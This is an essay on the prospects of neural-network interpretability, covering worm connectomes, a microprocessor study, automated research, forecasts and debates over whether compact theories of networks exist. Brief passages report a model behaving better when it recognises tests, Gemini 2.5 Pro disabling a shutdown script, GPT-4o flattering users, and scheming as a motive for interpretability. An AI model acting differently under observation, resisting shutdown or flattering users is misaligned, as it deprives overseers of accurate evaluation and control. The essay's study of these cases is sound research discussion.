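It is only partly true that we built neural networks ourselves. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are grown more than built. Our access to them is a stronger reason to expect faster understanding.

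### Complete records and repeatable experiments

With complete access, researchers can test every part of a network instead of a sample. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines language models in which most weights are zero, and tests what each remaining weight does across all the training data, not just in one task. A program runs the test because there are tens of thousands of these weights, too many to inspect by hand. According to the paper, a weight can pass the test without being fully understood.

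Researchers can also correct one another quickly when they study the same networks. For example, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could re-examine the clock-arithmetic models that Zhong and colleagues had trained two years earlier.

Knowing the training rule saves researchers a step that has taken a long time in other sciences. Simon and colleagues point out that people who study complex systems often have to infer the governing equations from observations, whereas programmers write a network's equations down before training starts. Research on curvature shows how much this can help. In 2021, researchers discovered that curvature settles at a threshold during training, and by 2025 Jeremy Cohen and others could model the whole path of training in realistic networks as a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature. That is fast for a science, but the result assumes that every step uses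 the whole dataset, and it describes how the weights move, not what they compute.

Known equations still leave a lot to find out. Simon and colleagues mention the Reynolds number, which indicates whether the flow in a pipe will be smooth or turbulent:

Re = density × speed × diameter / viscosity

The Reynolds number combines a fluid's speed, density and viscosity with the width of the pipe. For water moving at 10 centimetres a second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide, it is about 2,000, and the flow is smooth. At twice the speed it is about 4,000, and the flow is usually turbulent. The equations of fluid motion imply that only this combination matters, so engineers don't have to vary all four quantities separately. But Osborne Reynolds found where turbulence begins by watching dye in glass tubes.

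The number of possible experiments is another limit. With 50,000 nonzero weights, removing each weight in turn takes 50,000 experiments. Removing every possible pair would take 1.25 billion, and every group of three about 20 trillion. Parts of a network often matter only in combination, since one can take over when another fails, so researchers need some idea of what to look for even when each experiment takes little time or money. Some experiments are also expensive, such as repeating the training of a large commercial model.

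### The wiring of a worm

Biologists have had a nearly complete circuit diagram of one animal's nervous system since 1986. The animal is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long whose usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge cut worms into extremely thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope, and traced each neuron by hand from one photograph to the next. The work took 15 years (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). The map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical connections between neurons and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles.

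The worm's wiring diagram explained some behaviour almost at once. One set of motor neurons was arranged to move the worm forward, and another, facing the opposite way, to move it backward. Neurons under the skin of the tail connected to the forward circuit and those near the head to the backward one, which fits the way a worm moves away from a touch. Researchers confirmed this when they killed the supposed touch neurons with a laser and the worm no longer reacted to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair.

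Most other behaviour depends on neurons in the head, where the map showed no clear circuits. These neurons were so heavily interconnected that a few steps led from almost any neuron to almost any other. The photographs also couldn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured the signals directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head, and found a reliable connection in 1,310. They then compared the responses with the predictions of a simulation based on the wiring. The simulation was somewhat better than chance at identifying the pairs with strong responses. But across all pairs, its R² was below zero, so guessing the average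 response for every pair would have been more accurate. Agreement remained poor even when they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements.

Part of the reason is that some signals don't travel along the wiring. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons, and mutant worms that lack one form of this release matched the wiring diagram better. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) still describes the exact relation between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (Emmons, 2024) reports that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are unknown.

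Biologists never had complete access to the worm's nervous system, so the worm doesn't prove that complete access isn't enough, as people sometimes claim. The 1986 map left out the signs of the connections and all the signals that travel outside them. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, it also had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. An artificial network's weights include the strength and sign of every connection, and no signals travel outside those connections. The contrast between the worm's touch circuit and its head does carry over to artificial networks. The map was enough to understand the touch circuit, where a few neurons did one job in a few steps, much like the quotation-mark circuit in OpenAI's sparse models, but not the head, where everything was connected to everything else, as it is in an ordinary language model.

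The worm's history also gives some reason to hope that better tools will help. When Emmons and his colleagues mapped the male's tail decades later, software cut the tracing time from more than ten years to two, and mathematical analysis of the network identified functional groups of neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a success on a smaller scale, a simulation of a core group of neurons that control movement. The simulation showed a bias towards moving forward, which another team had also found.

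### A chip with nothing hidden

The microprocessor study that Tan cites is a fairer test, because the experimenters could see and change everything. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers. They removed transistors, and they also recorded the chip's activity while it started up the three games.

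Of the removals, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 transistors were necessary for only one or two games. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to brightness, but they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of brain tissue, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

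Some of the analyses found real structure. One tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another analysis reduced all the activity to six patterns. Two of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for reading or writing memory. Jonas and Kording still considered the results far from a satisfactory understanding. Electrical engineering students learn that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, but none of the analyses revealed this.

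*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a preprint, argues that interpretability researchers are repeating the mistake by applying probes, attention maps and activation swaps to networks without a prior theory of which structures do what. This criticism is fair for probing studies that only find a correlation, but less fair for experiments in which researchers start from a proposed algorithm and predict what a swap will do.

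Jonas and Kording blamed crude experiments for part of the failure. They thought removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can do the equivalent, since they can choose any input and change one thing about it. For example, a researcher might suspect that part of a chip adds binary digits. Adding 1 and 0 gives 1 with no carry, while adding 1 and 1 gives 0 and carries 1. The researcher can record the carry signal from the second sum, insert it into the first, and check whether the next digit goes up by one. The test takes minutes, but only someone who already has the idea of binary addition would think of it.

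Understanding a system still requires access to its internals. *Connectomes*, a review of wiring maps in neuroscience, argues that nobody could make meaningful progress reverse-engineering a microprocessor without a detailed wiring diagram. Complete access to neural networks should remove delays caused by missing measurements, but not those caused by missing concepts.

### Automating the research

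AI systems could make up for the shortage of researchers. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, and a year later Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues built an agent that runs interpretability experiments. Goodfire says it uses increasingly capable agents in its research with promising results, but its essay gives no figures.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a more ambitious system. Suppose a doctor notices that a medical model has blamed a patient's tiredness on iron deficiency because of an assumption about the patient's age group. The doctor objects in ordinary language. An agent turns the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, finds the features or circuits responsible, compares several ways of editing them, makes the change and checks for side effects. Barez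 reports no results for the system. It is also meant to repair models, not to explain them in general, so even many successful repairs could leave researchers with a separate explanation for each.

Barez contrasts this plan with systems that learn to answer questions about a model's activations. One of them, the predictive concept decoder, trains on about 100 million tokens of web text. It compresses a model's activations into 16 active concepts at a time and predicts the model's behaviour from those alone. Such a system could be a very useful instrument. Even if its predictions were perfect, though, researchers would still have to work out why those concepts were the right ones, and they would have a second network to understand.

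The most striking results so far are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unpublished model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and by 7 October outside mathematicians had had only a day to look for them.

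One obstacle in the mathematician's essay on interpretability is that proving theorems takes experienced people years, and a supply of checked proofs would help with that. The other is finding the correct statements to prove, and there is weaker evidence that AI can help with it. No person or AI system has yet defined a feature in a way that the field accepts. The Next Web reports that the manuscripts cover the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, and mathematicians had defined both problems long before. People also supplied the concepts in the experiment with Tycho's and Kepler's observations. That could change quickly, because a system that can prove hard theorems might also be good at proposing definitions and discarding the unhelpful ones.

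More experiments can make some problems worse. If a test gives a false positive one time in twenty, running it on 50,000 weights that do nothing of interest produces about 2,500 apparent discoveries. Méloux and colleagues already had thousands of explanations of one small network but no good reason to choose one. Automation would help most if people first agreed on what a successful explanation must predict, because agents could then discard failed explanations as fast as they produced them.

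### A subject that keeps changing

The worm that biologists study today has the same 302 neurons as it did in 1986, whereas companies replace their language models within months. The replacement may differ in its architecture, data or training. For example, the original method of representing word positions in a transformer worked badly for long texts, and Potts describes how engineers replaced it with better ones. An explanation that depended on the old method would now be out of date, even though the newer models are also transformers.

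Theories differ in how much of them would still apply if architectures changed. Induction heads, strictly defined, need attention layers, so an architecture without attention can't have them. But a language model would still need to look up earlier patterns, as induction heads do, because text would still contain repeated names and phrases. Knowing this has been useful even for models that rely little on attention. Potts notes that the discovery of induction heads helped engineers design better state space models, which process text largely without attention.

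Superposition is less tied to the transformer. It arises in the toy model with only sparse features, fewer dimensions than features and a nonlinear function, and any efficient architecture is likely to have all three. The training objective matters more, since changing the loss function altered how small networks shared their neurons. The rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones come from an argument about width. Theorists can repeat that argument for other architectures, but they have to derive new rules each time.

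Computational mechanics should be the theory least affected by a change of architecture, because it derives belief states from only the data and the task of prediction. It depends more on how the network is trained. Companies now train language models further with rewards for good answers, and a model trained this way may be able to do without information that an ideal predictor of text would keep. Singular learning theory applies to almost any network, but it idealises training, and researchers have to check how good the idealisation is for each new learning rule.

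Some evidence suggests that architecture matters less than it seems to. Simon and colleagues report that transformers and convolutional networks, an older design for images, perform about equally well when they have the same data, computation and training methods. In 2024 Huijie Zhang and colleagues found that image generators, which turn random noise into pictures, produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when their architectures differed. If the data largely determine what a network learns, the subject of a theory based on the data would stay fairly stable as architectures change. But two networks with identical outputs can compute them in different ways.

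The constant change also helps researchers test their theories. A theory based only on transformers might describe features peculiar to transformers, and researchers could not easily tell. Each new architecture lets them check the theory on a case it wasn't built on. If they publish a prediction before anyone has examined the new model, the test is like the one Newton's theory passed when astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations had placed it. New architectures provide such tests much more often than the discovery of planets does.

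### Dated forecasts

The best-known forecast comes from Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that he would "bet strongly" on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He meant a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power, in even very advanced models. That puts the date between April 2030 and April 2035, so the forecast can't have failed yet. He also wrote that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

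Neither statement implies that researchers will have a theory. A scan could be reliable because researchers had tested it on thousands of models with known faults, even if nobody could explain why it worked. Amodei cited a practical test of this kind, in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

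As of October 2026, Anthropic has a little under three months to meet its goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 if that means the start of the year, and a little under fifteen if it means the end. Success will be hard to judge because no one has a complete list of a model's problems, so no one can calculate what share of them has been detected. Researchers can plant flaws in a model and count how many a method finds, but flaws that arise on their own may be harder to detect. The shortcomings that Barez and colleagues list in their 2026 review suggest that the field is behind schedule.

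In August 2025 Potts wrote that he still had no success story in AI safety to point to. His example was an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, engineers diagnosed and fixed it without finding a circuit. Potts is optimistic about the long run, but he writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on testing its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

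Of these forecasts, only the one by Simon and colleagues is about theory. In 2026 they listed ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics to solve "in the next decade", or by about 2036. The problems include defining features, developing a theory of natural data, predicting scaling exponents, and finding out whether the sparse features and circuits that interpretability researchers study follow from a general tendency of training to find simple functions. If they do, theorists could derive many of the now separate findings from that tendency.

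These forecasters all have a stake in the answer. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and Simon and colleagues are recruiting people to their programme. Still, some of the ten problems will be easy to score in 2036. For example, it will be clear whether theorists have predicted the scaling exponents of realistic models from measurements of the data, architecture and learning rule. It will be harder to judge whether a definition of a feature has succeeded, because researchers would first have to agree on what the definition is for.

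## Whether a compact theory exists, and whether to wait for it

Anyone who predicts when a theory will arrive assumes that there is one to find. Some sceptics think that no account short enough for a person to grasp could ever explain a large network. This claim often appears alongside the claim that a theory will come late, but evidence for one does little to support the other. For example, physicists took 46 years to explain superconductivity, but the explanation was compact. Nobody expects ever to find a short theory of which numbers are in a telephone directory. The two claims also lead to different decisions. People can try to speed up a late theory or manage without it for now, but if there is no theory to find, they should look for something else.

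### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of text

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued for the second claim in a May 2025 AI Frontiers commentary. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte, or a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

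Hendrycks and Hiscott also find partial explanations inadequate. Such an explanation might cover a model's main features, but it would leave out a long tail of cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of the model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and the risks often lie in them. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the model to a driver who chooses one of two adjacent parking spaces and can't say why, because the choice depended on too many small influences to name.

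They also list explanations that failed on new cases. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished in another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed to carry out one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Such failures show the explanations were incomplete, but they are weak evidence that no complete explanation exists. The network that multiplies on a clock also seemed to lack a clean structure until someone reordered the numbers.

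Other researchers share the doubt. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told reporters at the AI conference NeurIPS in December 2025, "I suspect deep-learning models don't have a simple explanation" (NBC News, *At AI’s biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery*). He concludes that nobody can fully reverse engineer a large network in a form that a person could comprehend, though he expects progress in understanding how models behave. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in October 2024 that he didn't think people would ever interpret the inside of neural networks, for fundamental reasons. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, he hoped instead for AI that reaches its answers through parts people can interpret. Both men were giving expert opinions rather than reporting results.

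### Simple laws for things nobody can summarise

The argument from size is partly right. An explanation complete enough to predict everything a model does could replace the model, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program that does the same job. Nobody knows how short that program is, and training doesn't necessarily find it. For example, a single line of code can do the same sums as the clock-arithmetic network. But a language model also stores a huge number of unrelated facts, such as composers' birthdays, which no theory can compress much.

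A theory doesn't have to reproduce everything, though. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. To record where each one is and how fast it is moving takes six numbers, and at two bytes per number the record would fill about 300 billion terabytes. Almost none of it would compress. Yet the pressure of the air follows a simple law. Suppose a molecule of mass m is in a cubic box with sides of length L and moves towards one wall at speed vₓ. It hits that wall once every 2L/vₓ seconds and transfers momentum 2mvₓ each time, so it exerts an average force of mvₓ²/L. Adding up the forces from N molecules, dividing by the area of the wall and treating all three directions alike gives

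PV = ⅓Nm × (average of v²)

where P is the pressure, V is the volume and v is a molecule's full speed. The details of the molecules affect the pressure only through one average, which is proportional to temperature. Chance variations in that average are of the order of 1/√N, or less than one part in a hundred billion.

A lack of structure can even guarantee a law. If no shorter program can produce a string of a million 0s and 1s, about half its digits must be 1s, because if 60% were, a standard code could store the string in about 971,000 bits.

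Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that complex systems can have simple laws at a higher level. They point out that meteorologists don't track single molecules, and they recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. So Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explanations that start from neurons and circuits, but not to every general theory.

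The scaling laws resemble the gas law, since the loss is an average over a vast number of predictions. But the comparison also partly supports the sceptics, because the details of a gas mostly cancel out, while many of a network's details are what it was trained to learn. Engineers can use the gas law even though it doesn't predict where any one molecule will be. Someone checking a model for safety may need to know exactly what it will do with one rare request.

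Some laws describe how a system is organised instead of its averages. A telephone directory can't be compressed, but anyone who knows that it is in alphabetical order can find any number in it. The human genome has about three billion letters, but a table of 64 entries is enough to translate its genes into proteins. The claims that features are directions and that predictors keep track of belief states could be rules of this kind. They could hold for every language model and let us make correct predictions about new ones, without giving a short description of any of them. The argument from size gives no reason to think that such rules don't exist.

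### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposing view as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. It doesn't cover answers a network may have memorised or collections of faulty rules of thumb it may rely on.

They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the principle is true. The field's explanations are supposed to match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. If those steps were beyond human understanding, people couldn't follow any explanation that matched them. This argument shows that the field depends on the principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

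Their account of generalisation gives the principle some support. The world has regularities, the training data reflects them, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns them. Regularities allow shorter descriptions. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. A network that does well on new inputs should therefore contain something shorter than a list of its answers.

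But a shorter description may be no easier to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge with the example of a zip file, and it may still be very long. Suppose a network uses a million local rules, each of which covers a thousand cases. Together, the rules are far shorter than a list of a billion answers. A person could understand any one of them, but nobody could learn them all. Explanatory optimism would then be true of each rule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right about the whole network. Language may well depend on a large number of local rules like these.

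The rules might not even combine into a single explanation. In a comment on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a mathematician asked whether researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data but none for all of it. Similarly, a flat map can show any town with almost no distortion, but not the whole globe.

It isn't obvious what evidence would count against the principle, because its defenders could always say that whatever nobody understands is memorisation. To rule out that reply, researchers would have to identify generalisation from behaviour alone, by finding inputs that the network handles well even though they are unlike its training data. They could then test whether the parts they understand account for its success on those inputs. If the parts they don't understand were responsible, and years of work with better tools didn't reduce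 their share, that would be evidence against the principle. Failing to explain one network wouldn't be enough, because researchers might just lack the right concept.

They would also have to decide beforehand what "understand" means. Ayonrinde has proposed teaching people concepts that machines have learned, which seems a reasonable way to extend human understanding. But if people can take unlimited time and learn any number of new concepts, almost nothing could refute the principle.

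### DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for nearly complete reverse engineering of networks. This decision prompted Bau's defence of curiosity. The team now chooses a problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, then looks for a proxy task, a measurable test of progress on today's models. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including reading a model's written reasoning. When they explore without a set task, they aim to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising.

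Nanda's team used work at Anthropic as their main example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving on the company's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This result was useful and didn't require a circuit or a theory. But Nanda's team noted that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. They doubted that this had happened, but a good theory of what directions represent would make it easier to rule out.

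In another case, the researchers didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

The change followed a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 the team had mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing what a lower but still nonzero error meant in practice. They learned more from proxy tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where the autoencoders did worse than they had expected. They still consider the autoencoders useful for finding things nobody was looking for.

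Their picture of a network resembles Hendrycks and Hiscott's. They think it has some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They think the field has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the long tail. But they say their decision doesn't depend on this picture. They can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment, and they want part of the field to continue it.

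A critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less had they considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but replies that too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. The team also admits that it is hard to tell how many researchers are already taking the ambitious approach.

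### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao defended the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself and not for OpenAI's whole team. His first argument is that you can't always tell from a model's behaviour what it is doing, particularly if it is scheming (hiding its real aims). He compares the problem to fixing a computer program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, or look inside the program with a debugger, which may quickly show that several of their assumptions were false.

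He also expects future AI to be very different from current models. Without knowing why a safety method works, researchers can't tell when it will stop working. Gao writes that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users just hope they last long enough.

His evidence of progress is that circuits are getting simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small identifies who received something in a sentence. Their circuit included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the layers of neurons unexplained. With weight-sparse models, OpenAI's researchers have explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this isn't quite a fair comparison, because they trained the sparse models to be easy to understand. He also says that neurons picked at random from these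 models are much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits, so even these networks may be partly messy.

Gao hopes to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and use what he learns to tackle GPT-2. He wants researchers to measure progress by replacing parts of a model with their explanations and checking whether the model still performs as well. For example, they could replace a neuron's activations with values predicted from its written description. He admits that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit makes it worth trying.

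One reader of the essay argued that it is impossible, because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold. Answering even one question with certainty, the reader said, would require checking that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic if researchers settle for strong but inconclusive evidence.

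Another reader defended Gao on practical grounds, arguing that developers who use a warning sign inside a model to decide how to train it may teach the model to hide the sign. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause instead. The reader thought that current approaches could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI.

The two programmes overlap. Nanda's team accepts a successful prediction about a network as a proxy task, and welcomes complicated methods if they work. Gao agrees that researchers need regular feedback from experiments. The programmes disagree mainly about whether to measure success by what an explanation lets people do or by how much of the network it explains.

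### Neurons with one main job

Nick Cammarata, who helped develop the older view as a co-author of *Zoom In*, had become pessimistic about interpretability, according to *The Beauty of Something Grown*. On 15 October 2026, he published an essay for Goodfire arguing that most neurons in large models are understandable after all. He had looked again at InceptionV1's "cat or car" neuron and decided that it detects V shapes, which appear in both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

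Cammarata thinks superposition explains much less than researchers believed. He proposes that a neuron starts with one meaning and develops related ones during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary study of the open model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. He estimated that about 90% of these sides had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs.

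In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but the result also depends on what counts as one meaning, and Nanda objected that the essay's definition was too loose. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata had not yet published the accompanying technical paper when the essay appeared.

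Even if he is right, an understandable network may have no short explanation. Describing each neuron in GPT-2 XL in ten words would take about three million words. Many of the neurons he describes are very specific, such as one for feeling vindicated when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative. A huge list of such neurons is compatible with the argument from size. The compact part would be the rule by which neurons acquire new meanings. To count as a theory, that rule would have to predict which meanings a neuron will acquire, not just explain them afterwards.

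Cammarata also suggests that explaining a whole network may be easier than isolating one important concept such as deception. Each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, much as each answer in a crossword helps with the next. If this is right, new explanations should come faster as researchers understand more of the network. It would also be a reason to doubt the pragmatic strategy of concentrating on one problem at a time.

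Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He worries that understanding individual neurons won't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and there are far too many combinations of neurons to check them all. Gao's reaction was also muted, according to a post that thezvi quotes.

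### Facts about networks and the time available

Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Researchers could measure how much of a network's performance depends on the messy part, and whether dangerous behaviour can arise there without leaving signs in the legible part. They could also test whether Cammarata's explanations become easier to find as they accumulate. Gao's case would be stronger if the share of messy computation were low enough, or if the most serious failures turned out to be hidden in it.

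Other parts depend on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Suppose full understanding would take ten years. If dangerous AI arrives in three, even a guaranteed success would come too late. If it arrives in twenty, a one-in-ten chance of success might be worth a lot of effort. So someone could reasonably choose pragmatic work while believing that a compact theory exists, or choose the ambitious approach while doubting it. Nanda's team thinks human-level AI may be fairly close. Supporters of the ambitious approach hope that there are more than a few years left, or that AI systems will do much of the research.

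Nanda's team and Gao disagree about future AI, partly over facts and partly over time. The team expects that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will be fairly similar to today's language models, so it makes sense to study current models closely. Gao expects larger differences and wants knowledge that will still apply despite them. The team accepts that more basic research makes sense for people who share his expectation, but warns that it is hard to know what will carry over. They gave superposition as an example of a topic likely to last, and ten months later Cammarata argued that the field had overestimated it.
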